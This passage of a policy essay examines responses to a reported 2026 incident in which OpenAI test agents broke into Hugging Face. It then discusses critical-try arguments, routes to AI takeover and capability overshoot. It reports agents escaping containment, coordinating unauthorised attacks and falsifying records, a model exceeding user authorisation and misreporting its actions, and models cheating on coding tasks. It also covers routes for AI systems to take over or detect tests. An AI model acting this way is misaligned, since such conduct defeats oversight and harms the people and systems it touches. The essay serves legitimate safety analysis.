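The investigation had serious limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the researchers said that, except where noted, it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits. They also wrote that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in had affected some decisions about drafting and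 redaction, though they stood by their findings.

The researchers' remit did not cover the earlier warnings or OpenAI's handling of them. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI on 9 September that the company had known of the agents' behaviour and let the tests continue. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), he also complained that the researchers could not question the internal model, which was involved in 95% of the attack activity.

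A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a forum post about the findings, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams wrote that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the incident, and that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined it did so with OpenAI's consent.

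### What companies did voluntarily

OpenAI's own corrections had some effect. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the run ended about two and a half hours later. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to the break-in came 11 days after the agents escaped. Detection was about a thousand times faster in September, but the agent still got out. OpenAI then suspended training, testing and tool use for its most powerful models until it had added more precautions.

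Later that month OpenAI dropped its plan to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In internal tests the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its instructions. OpenAI had also identified persistence as a factor in the July break-in, so its decision to drop the release is modest evidence that it applied a lesson from the break-in to another model. But OpenAI set the safety standard itself and could have lowered it, and by the end of November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

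President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI of all kinds.) The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out the four layers of control that they promised:

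1. Internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, including measures to stop them hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of independent board members that receives the results and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

Trump called the commitments "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that the agreement has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

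On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The first deadline falls more than five months after the break-in, but it gives outsiders something definite to check, which the September text did not.

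Two companies also brought in outside assessors on a longer-term basis. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

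Assessors already inside a company might have recognised the message board's importance in May or June. The investigators arrived on 29 July, more than two weeks after the attack. Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners who work inside large banks, but bank examiners have legal authority, and a bank can't end the arrangement if it dislikes what they find.

### What the government could compel

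The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has taken the most forceful federal action so far. It began an inquiry in the summer and sent Anthropic and OpenAI compulsory demands for documents in mid-October, as it confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

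The demands oblige the companies to hand over evidence but not to change how they test models. The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, and it has used that power against companies that failed to protect customers' data. That power is harder to apply to the Hugging Face break-in, because no consumer had bought the agents that broke in. The FTC may have more success with false claims about safety, so it might have a case against a company that broke its public promises under the accord.

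A private lawsuit may produce a binding limit sooner. On 29 September the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators the next day that negligence, product liability and consumer protection law might all apply. But criminal law usually depends on a person's intent, which is hard to find when an agent acts on its own. Ohm suggested strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. That rule would not have covered the break-in unless a court counted Hugging Face as critical infrastructure.

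Congress has passed nothing in response. Two congressmen, one from each party, had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act by 24 July, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The Senate hearing on 30 September, which OpenAI's chief executive declined to attend, ended without agreement on what to do next. Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. METR's president, Chris Painter, wanted companies and the government to publish more about capabilities and incidents. He stressed in his written testimony that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. OpenAI has asked for mandatory national rules, including testing standards and independent assessments, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*.

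Trump has created a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, with 120 days to report. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that its charter directs it to consider whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about hacking incidents. But the material released with the announcement gave the force no role in enforcing the accord, and Trump had ruled out federal AI regulation, as El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* points out.

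### Was the break-in overread?

Some people think the incident was less novel than it sounded. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, told reporters in July that his company's agents already achieved similar results without the latest models. The Breakthrough Journal essay made much the same point. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos told the Senate hearing that AI was mostly making attacks on industrial systems faster and easier. He gave the example of an attacker who used AI to help target a Mexican water utility. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

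The details also count against the most frightening interpretation. The test ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards, the main model was never meant for release, and the agents were trying to pass a test. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, placed the break-in and two other incidents at Level 2 on its scale for loss of control.

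The incident was not a fluke. In a report published in May, METR had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed break-outs of their own. Suiche's point is also less reassuring than it seems, because if ordinary agents can do this, restricting the most advanced models won't be enough.

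The incident seems less alarming judged by its damage, which was limited, than by the agents' coordination. OpenAI describes it as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called it a major warning shot and perhaps the last one.

### Why some responses were faster

Comparing responses to the same kind of harm gives the clearest evidence that governments' existing legal powers matter. Indonesia could already block online services and acted on Grok in about two weeks. The EU took 11 months because it had to pass legislation to ban the tools. Italy's privacy regulator could already restrict Replika, while New York's legislators had to write a law first.

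A regulator can have relevant authority and still respond slowly. The FTC and the European Commission both had authority from the start, but they normally have to establish a violation before they can punish it. The DMV could restrict Waymo first and leave the company to prove that it had fixed the problem. The fastest response to AI conduct inside the United States thus relied on a preventive rule, a permit requirement. Nobody needs a permit to test a dangerous AI model inside a laboratory. Whitford (2026), in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, describes American lawmakers as struggling with incidents of this kind, which are serious but don't threaten an imminent catastrophe.

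Power probably doesn't explain everything. A video of a robotaxi dodging police cars had 3.3 million views and was easy to understand, while the Hugging Face investigators had to work through thousands of pages of machine-written messages. The politics also differed. Taking robotaxis off Californian freeways does the country little harm, but senators from both parties warned at the September hearing that slowing AI development could help China. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government that censors its own internet would let rogue agents operate freely. Four cases are too few to separate these factors. They also probably make society look more responsive than it is, because all four are harms that somebody noticed.

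### When warning shots lead to policy

Several witnesses and researchers called the summer's incidents warning shots. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told senators, "Next time, we may not be so lucky." A warning shot gives governments an opportunity to act but doesn't guarantee that they will, and political scientists have studied when they do.

John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that problems, proposals and political support develop largely separately. A law becomes possible when the three come together, often after a disaster, and the opportunity soon passes. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared several kinds of disaster and found that earthquakes had changed American policy more than hurricanes had, partly because an organised group of scientists and engineers had pressed for specific measures. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil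 spill fits this account. Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for well over a decade, then passed a law within 17 months of the spill.

Having a proposal ready helps a bill pass before support for it fades. Suppose support for a new law halves every two months after an incident. A bill that takes two months to pass would still have half its original support at the end, but one that takes a year would have less than 2%.

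The four cases broadly match the theory. The EU added its ban to a bill that was already moving, as the American drug law of 1938 had built on a pending bill after the elixir deaths. California had adopted its new permit rules six months before it used them on Waymo. Within days of the Hugging Face break-in, a proposal appeared for a government kill switch. It isn't obvious that one would have helped, because OpenAI could have stopped its tests in June and its staff advised that this wasn't necessary. Rules about who has to stop a test, and on what evidence, would address that failure more directly, but they are harder to explain to the public.

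The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless governments stop companies from building it, thinks society is poorly prepared to use warning shots. Its president, Nate Soares, argued in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) that COVID-19 should have been a warning about engineered viruses, but governments had not even banned gain-of-function research in response. He saw little reason to expect better with AI. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, accept that AI warning shots may come but argue that people must prepare beforehand to make use of them.

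The American government did restrict federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025, but that was more than five years after the COVID-19 pandemic began, which is far too slow for a technology that changes within months. The aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in also partly supports MIRI. People drew different lessons from it, about liability, transparency or competition with China, and nearly five months later it had led to no new American law. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, had called in July for enforceable standards to replace voluntary ones, but mostly more voluntary ones followed. A pledge like the accord could even make legislation less likely, by giving politicians a way to show that they have acted.

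MIRI is too pessimistic if it means that warning shots rarely matter. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted more outside scrutiny after the summer than before it, and California restricted Waymo after a near miss. Governments have sometimes responded well to much larger near misses. In October 1962 the Cuban Missile Crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Within ten months they had set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. They moved that quickly partly because their diplomats had been negotiating a test ban since 1958.

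## Harms that cannot be corrected afterwards

The American and Soviet governments both survived the Cuban Missile Crisis and set up a hotline afterwards. Premise 2 of the repeated-game argument requires that early AI harms also leave someone able to respond. Premise 6 requires that what people learn from those harms still applies to systems capable of causing irrecoverable harm.

Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error can't protect people from the worst dangers. He called the reactive approach "unworkable" because "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." He sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims could recover. A worldwide recession or a conventional world war is global but endurable. Genocide can be terminal for a people but not for humanity. An existential risk is both global and terminal. It would wipe out intelligent life that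 began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce what that life could achieve, so it includes outcomes that people survive but can never put right. One of Bostrom's examples was a superintelligent machine given the wrong goals by mistake.

He added that people's instincts and institutions developed in response to recurring dangers such as epidemics, wars and industrial accidents. Nobody has witnessed an existential disaster, so people may not fear one enough.

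Bostrom's claim is true by definition for the terminal event, but it leaves open whether people can learn enough from smaller events to avoid the terminal one. He counts the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, as the first existential risk that humans created, because some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't settle the question by setting off a bomb, so they relied on calculations that drew on years of small, safe experiments.

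### Surviving many rounds

Let p(k) be the chance that round k brings an irrecoverable harm, given that society got through the rounds before it. The chance of getting through n rounds is then

(1 − p(1)) × (1 − p(2)) × … × (1 − p(n)).

The chance of survival is the product of 1 − p(k) over the rounds so far, so each new round either lowers it or leaves it unchanged. If every p(k) is below one, the chance of survival stays above some fixed positive level only if the p(k) add up to a finite total. Because 1 − p is never larger than e^(−p), the product is never larger than e^(−S), where S is the sum of the p(k) so far. If S grows without limit, the chance of survival therefore falls towards zero. If S levels off, the later rounds are so safe that they barely reduce it.

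Here are three cases that all start with a danger of 2%.

| What happens to the danger | Number of rounds | Chance of surviving them all |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at 2% | 20 | About 67% |
| It halves each round | Unlimited | About 96% |
| It grows by half each round | 8 | About 33% |

In the last case, society has an 85% chance of getting through the first four rounds, but the risk in the eighth round alone is 34%. Someone who looked back after round four would probably see a clean record and might be misled into expecting it to continue.

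Long-run survival may be unlikely even if the danger falls every round. Suppose the danger is 1 in 50 in the first round, 1 in 51 in the second, 1 in 52 in the third, and so on. The chance of surviving every round so far drops to one half after 49 rounds and keeps falling towards zero, because the danger shrinks so slowly that the sum of the risks grows without limit.

More rounds help only if learning lowers the danger faster than growing capability raises it. If capability growth alone would raise the danger by half each round, learning has to cut that increased level by a third each round to keep the danger constant.

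Nobody can measure the risk of an irreversible catastrophe by waiting to see whether it happens. If the risk were a constant 14% per round, society would still have about a 5% chance of surviving 20 rounds, so 20 safe rounds can't confidently rule out a risk that large. They are even weaker evidence of safety in round 21 if the systems in that round are more capable.

Another way to keep the total finite is to stop playing rounds, which for AI would mean no longer building more capable systems. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that halting technological growth isn't safe if a risky technology already exists. They find that the rate of growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high, because growth can bring technical remedies sooner and make a society rich enough to pay more for safety. Their result concerns technology in general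 and seems to fit nuclear weapons, which remain dangerous for as long as countries keep them. But if most of the danger from AI comes with each new system, a pause would remove much more of the danger than it would for nuclear weapons.

### Yudkowsky's three failures

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky argues that AI has a round that society must survive without practice, because humanity gets only one real attempt at building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI vastly more capable than people. He uses three historical failures to explain why the usual reassurances don't change that.

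NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to fade. Its engineers had built it to accept new software by radio so that they could fix faults they hadn't foreseen. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The engineers permanently lost contact with the lander, so they couldn't send another update to correct the mistake.

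Yudkowsky compares a repair channel to an aeroplane's wings, which hold the plane up without making it weightless. An error or a hostile AI system could likewise damage the monitoring and shutdown controls that people would use to respond. In a mild example, some of the agents in OpenAI's tests learned to falsify records that investigators later relied on. Viking's repair channel was still useful. NASA had planned for about 90 days on the surface, and early in the mission engineers spent several days using remote commands to free a stuck pin in the lander's sampling arm.

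The second failure is Mars Observer, an $813 million spacecraft that went silent in 1993, three days before it should have entered orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve, built up in the pipes over the 11-month flight, and exploded when the spacecraft used its propulsion system. NASA had flown earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers and knew the physics extremely well. Yudkowsky writes that all of this helped but wasn't enough, and nobody understands what goes on inside an AI model nearly as well as NASA understood space.

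Whether something counts as a single try depends on who has to survive the failure. The loss ended the mission, but, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, it was not final for humanity. Three years later NASA launched Mars Global Surveyor with versions of most of the lost instruments, and that mission succeeded.

His third example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 after its experience of the First World War. The line left a gap at the Ardennes, a forest that French commanders expected to delay an invader for at least three days and probably a week, long enough to bring up troops. In May 1940 the German army came through too fast for them to respond, and France fell. The invasion was gradual in the sense that one battalion crossed the border after another, but France couldn't rebuild its defences between battalions. The lessons of the previous war had also made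 its generals confident about the wrong things.

France regained its freedom in 1944 because allies beyond Germany's reach were still fighting. If AI systems disempowered everyone, no allies would be left to help.

### Small errors and safe tests

Yudkowsky thinks people who take comfort from a long series of survivable errors commit the fallacy of composition, the assumption that a whole must share a property of its parts. A shoe company can redesign a shoe many times, but it usually goes out of business only once. France could lose many soldiers and skirmishes without losing the war, but that did not give it a second chance at the war. Barnett's "last try" is also a single try, however many came before it.

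The record so far doesn't establish premise 2. AI systems have made thousands of recoverable mistakes, but that doesn't show that all possible mistakes are recoverable.

Yudkowsky also argues that to experiment safely, researchers have to use a system that couldn't kill everyone if it tried. A system that reasons well will know that it couldn't, and may behave accordingly. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. A thief might well return the ten dollars, because stealing so little isn't worth the trouble, and lending ten dollars a hundred more times wouldn't help much. The system's inability to kill everyone makes the test safe but also unlike the case that matters, and this difference gives a capable system a motive for the concealed failures described earlier.

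Some people hope that several superintelligent systems would keep one another in check. Yudkowsky replies that this is another plan that has to work the first time, because nobody could try a different one if it failed.

Yudkowsky's argument is convincing about the kind of problem AI might pose, but having only one try doesn't show how likely failure is. All three of his examples are failures, yet Viking 1, NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, landed safely, and Germany's 1940 invasion succeeded on its only try. He expects bad odds for a separate reason, that AI developers don't understand what they are building. He argues that good engineers succeed at dangerous projects partly by refusing those beyond their understanding. An aerospace engineer asked to make a contagious virus that cures ageing would say no, however careful their methods. Someone who thinks researchers understand AI better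 than that, or soon will, could accept his whole account of single tries and still expect success.

### Carlsmith's four routes to takeover

Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, also distinguishes having only one try from being likely to fail it. (Alignment is the work of giving AI systems the motives their makers would want them to have.) Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because someone who drank a deadly poison couldn't learn from the mistake. People drink anyway because poison is so unlikely. People also succeeded at something as hard as landing on the Moon on their first try, after practising in less dangerous settings that were similar enough to the real one. Carlsmith thinks the main worry is that nobody can practise like this with AI, and he stresses that this claim needs its own argument.

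Carlsmith also asks whether there has to be a critical try at all. For takeover, it would come when AI systems first gain what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Before that point, people are safe from a takeover because the systems aren't strong enough, but afterwards their safety depends on what the systems choose to do. Carlsmith describes four ways AI systems could gain this advantage.

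| Route | What AI systems could do | Could society avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | A single agent could take over without help from other AI agents | Yes, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough compared with any one agent |
| Coordination | Several agents could take over together, and are able to coordinate | Harder, but people could rely less on AI to restrain other AI, or prevent agents from coordinating |
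| Separate action over a short period | Enough agents could seek power at about the same time to disempower people, without coordinating | Harder still, because preventing coordination isn't enough |
| Separate action over a long period | The same, but spread over a longer time | Easier than the short version, because people have longer to notice and correct each case |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to rule out the first route entirely. That may be harder than it looks from the table. He counts copies of an AI system as one agent if they share an origin and are working towards the same outcome in the world, so a single agent could be running on thousands of computers.

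Closing the first route could also open the second, because the most obvious defence against a superintelligent hacker is another superintelligent system, and the two might join forces. Carlsmith thinks that keeping agents from coordinating could be an important defence while they are only somewhat smarter than people, but would be difficult once they are much smarter. The Hugging Face incident is discouraging because the agents got round their isolation from one another even though they were far from superintelligent.

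Agents could also act at the same time without having planned to. A war or natural disaster might make seizing power more attractive to many of them at once, or one agent's visible attempt might prompt others to join in.

Reactive governance helps most with the fourth route. If one agent escapes from a laboratory and another escapes six months later, people may have dealt with the first before the second gets out. If the escapes are only days apart, they probably won't have. A society that responds quickly could therefore survive a series of escapes that would overwhelm a slower one.

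Carlsmith notes that there may be no precise moment when AI gains the advantage. Each new system might have a better chance than the last of succeeding if it tried to take over. In the survival calculation, p(k) would then rise over several rounds instead of jumping from zero in a single round. Society might therefore see a failed attempt before a successful one, which would serve as a warning, though nobody could count on getting it.

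One commenter on his essay warned that people could lose control without an AI takeover. They might start a process they can't stop, or one they could stop but won't. The harm could become irrecoverable even with no hostile AI system involved.

### What weaker systems can teach

Most of the researchers who disagree with Yudkowsky accept that a critical try is coming. Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He objected that Yudkowsky often blurs this with a different claim, that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano expects researchers to learn a great deal. For instance, they can already build small models that show alignment failures and test remedies on them. In his view, the unusual difficulty is that nothing forces a company to solve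 the problem before it builds the dangerous system. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder for scientists.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that people could gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. In the 2026 essay he denies ever having claimed that anyone must solve alignment by pure theory, but he doubts that information from weaker systems will be enough.

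Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, commented on Yudkowsky's essay with his own view, which closely matches the survival calculation. At each level of AI capability, Marks writes, there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that chance depends a good deal on what people did with weaker systems. They can study those systems, use them to do safety research, and strengthen the world's defences. How much this helps depends on how long people have, how well they use the time, and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones. Marks expects only a limited number of such rounds, ending either in a catastrophe or when people hand the problem over to AI systems that can manage it from then on.

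Marks is more optimistic on that last point than the general formula requires. If the rounds stop, the total danger is finite and society has some chance of surviving. But the handover is itself a critical try, perhaps the most important one, because people who trusted the wrong systems might not be able to take back control.

In an earlier exchange with Yudkowsky, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave a more specific reason to expect useful lessons. A deliberate takeover requires AI systems that both want power and are able to seize it, and Shlegeris sees no strong reason why the two should arrive together. If systems begin to want power while they are still weak, people have a good chance of detecting this and can then test ways to prevent it. If systems become far more capable than people before they want power, people can get their help with safety in the meantime. The danger is greatest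 if the two changes come too close together for anyone to use the interval.

He also rejected the idea that a change of conditions is alarming in itself. A machine built in America usually works in Australia. To show that safety methods will fail on stronger systems, someone has to explain which differences matter and why.

Yudkowsky answered with a hypothetical example in which two dozen things change between AI systems that can't kill everyone and systems that can. Researchers notice 12 of the changes in earlier systems and discover another six by looking hard for them, which leaves six surprises. If a third of the researchers' safety methods then fail, Yudkowsky thinks everyone dies. Shlegeris saw no reason to expect so many changes if capabilities grew gradually.

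Yudkowsky's conclusion also depends on how the safety methods fit together. Suppose three methods each have a two-thirds chance of still working, and they fail independently. If society needs all three, its chance of success is about 30%. If any one is enough, as when each is a monitor that can trigger a shutdown, the chance is about 96%. The second figure is too high if the methods share a weakness, and a system clever enough to defeat one monitor may well be able to defeat the others. Even so, engineers can choose to build in redundancy, and none of Yudkowsky's historical examples shows that it can't work.

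### How much has to carry over

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, commented on Yudkowsky's essay that both sides think some lessons will carry over to stronger systems, but they disagree about how many. In his view, nothing in the essay settles that.

A small difference in how much danger learning removes each round has a large effect on the chance of survival. Take the earlier case in which the danger starts at 2% and capability growth alone would raise it by half each round. If learning removes 20% of the danger each round, society has about a 58% chance of surviving ten rounds, and the danger is still rising. If learning removes 40%, the chance is about 88%, and the danger is falling. Two people who agree on nearly everything else about AI could therefore reach opposite conclusions about reactive governance because they disagree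 about how much learning reduces the danger.

Recent evidence is mixed on whether lessons from one AI failure help with the next. Waymo's fixes after May 2026 did not keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes in November, although the cars, the roads and the type of mistake were much the same. OpenAI noticed an escaped agent far sooner in September than it had in July, but it had not prevented the escape. In a discussion with Yudkowsky about AI models that cheat on programming tasks, Shlegeris believed that cheating had become rarer because developers had improved their methods, even as the models grew more capable. Another participant later replied that newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were cheating more than their predecessors and doing it better. None of these systems could have taken over much, so the cases are only indirect evidence about systems that could. Still,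 if lessons often fail to carry over between such similar systems, people should be wary of assuming that they will carry over to very different ones.

In another comment on the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, treats "first" as a matter of degree. The first rocket to leave the atmosphere was very much a first try, while launching a capsule identical to ten that have already carried astronauts to the space station and back is hardly one, even if the astronauts are new. He uses "critical" to mean only that failure would be unacceptable.

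Kokotajlo expects the decisive AI systems to be close to the first-rocket end of the scale. Developers tend to combine many changes in each new model, so such a system will probably differ from its predecessors in several ways at once. It may be able to tell that it is running a real research programme and not a test of one. Even if it has followed its instructions in every test, it could also arrive at beliefs that no test had exposed it to after long discussions with thousands of copies of itself.

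He also expects more than one critical try, because each generation of AI systems will help to build the next, and an aligned generation could produce a misaligned one. If there were only one try, and developers were no more overconfident than people usually are, he would put the chance of success at about two-thirds. The chance of succeeding at two independent tries with those odds would be about 44%. After allowing for secrecy, poor understanding of AI and pressure from competitors, he puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if companies follow their current plans. His overall estimate of catastrophe is lower, because governments might agree on rules that change those plans. These are one person's rough judgements, and the result depends heavily on them. If the chance of failure per try were 5% instead of 33%, society would have a 90% chance of getting through two.

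Kokotajlo suggests two ways to improve the odds. Developers can make an attempt less of a first try by running large, realistic tests of almost the same situation, as long as they can keep the system from recognising the tests. They can also make the attempt less critical by adding layers of monitoring and backup, and by giving AI systems something to gain from cooperating, so that a failure is less likely to become a catastrophe. The second approach seems more promising for reactive governance because it can turn an irrecoverable harm into one people can still correct, though someone has to put those layers in place before the failure happens.

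Another commenter asked whether interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, could help. One participant put much of their remaining hope in it, since it might catch a dangerous system in time and turn a critical failure into an ordinary one. Someone else replied that the company would then carry on anyway, for fear that a competitor would catch up. OpenAI did carry on with its test after the alert in June 2026, but it suspended training of its most powerful models after the alert in September.

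## When capabilities grow faster than the response

Premise 5 of the repeated-game argument requires a correction to arrive before the next, larger harm. A government can act competently and still act too late if AI improves faster than the government can write good rules.

### A model of overshoot

Let L be the response lag and T the time in which the relevant capability doubles. The capability then doubles L/T times before the correction takes effect. The overshoot, meaning how much more capable AI systems become during the lag, is

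2^(L/T).

The table applies this to the lags for California's restriction of Waymo (counted from November), the EU's ban on nudification tools, and New York's law on companion chatbots.

| Response lag | Overshoot if T is 12 months | If T is 4 months | If T is 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| 11 months | 1.9 | 6.7 | 45 |
| 2 years | 4 | 64 | 4,096 |

The overshoot depends only on the ratio of the lag L to T, so halving L reduces it as much as doubling T. If AI starts to improve twice as fast and the lag stays the same, the overshoot is squared, so 6.7 becomes 45.

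Capabilities may not double at a steady rate. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, an 11-month lag produces an overshoot of about 12. A regulator who measured the doubling time when the harm appeared and assumed it would stay constant would have planned for 6.7.

The model's biggest omission is that harm need not grow in proportion to capability. Suppose harm grows as capability raised to some power b. An overshoot of 6.7 then means 6.7 times as much harm if b is 1, 45 times as much if b is 2, and only 2.6 times as much if b is one half, perhaps because organisations keep new models away from important work. Nobody knows b for most harms, and it can change suddenly, as in the earlier example of a ten-step biological attack.

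Some corrections also stay useful however capable AI becomes. The EU's ban on tools that make nudified images, for example, applies no matter how well the tools work. But a repair to one model's behaviour may be worthless for its successor, so overshoot matters most when a correction is closely fitted to a particular system.

The model also needs a measure of capability that can double. A common choice is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. Its doubling time gives T a value, although doubling the horizon doesn't make a system twice as dangerous. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the horizon for software tasks doubled every three months on the trend for 2025 alone, or every four months on the trend for 2024 and 2025 together. Redwood Research also found a doubling time of about three months, even after excluding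 successes that cost too much.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined whether AI progress is speeding up. METR's researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The company gave them data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let them interview staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

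They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and they thought the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. One input was Anthropic's index, which combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports.

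METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the change. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research, though it stressed that this number was very uncertain too. People still ran the research and used AI mainly as an assistant.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and individual productivity is different from the speed of the whole company. Both figures could still be right. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would then make the whole only 2.2 times as fast, unless it took over more kinds of work. METR saw no major bottleneck that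 would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times.

The headline figure may be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. Outsiders also can't examine most of the evidence METR found most useful, because Anthropic redacted it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He replied that publishing what drives the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

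METR's result is more credible because it contradicted both Anthropic and METR's own expectations. METR concluded that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up.

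If the pace really has doubled, and a point on the index represents as much capability as before, then T has halved at one of the leading companies, and the overshoot for any given response lag is the square of what it was.

### Attacks on test networks

Britain's AISI measures one dangerous ability directly. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon for cybersecurity tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If the response lags by 11 months, the revision alone raises the overshoot from a factor of about 2.6 to about 5.1.

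The AI Security Institute (AISI) also lets models attack simulated company networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps to compromise. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A later version finished in six of ten attempts and also beat a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

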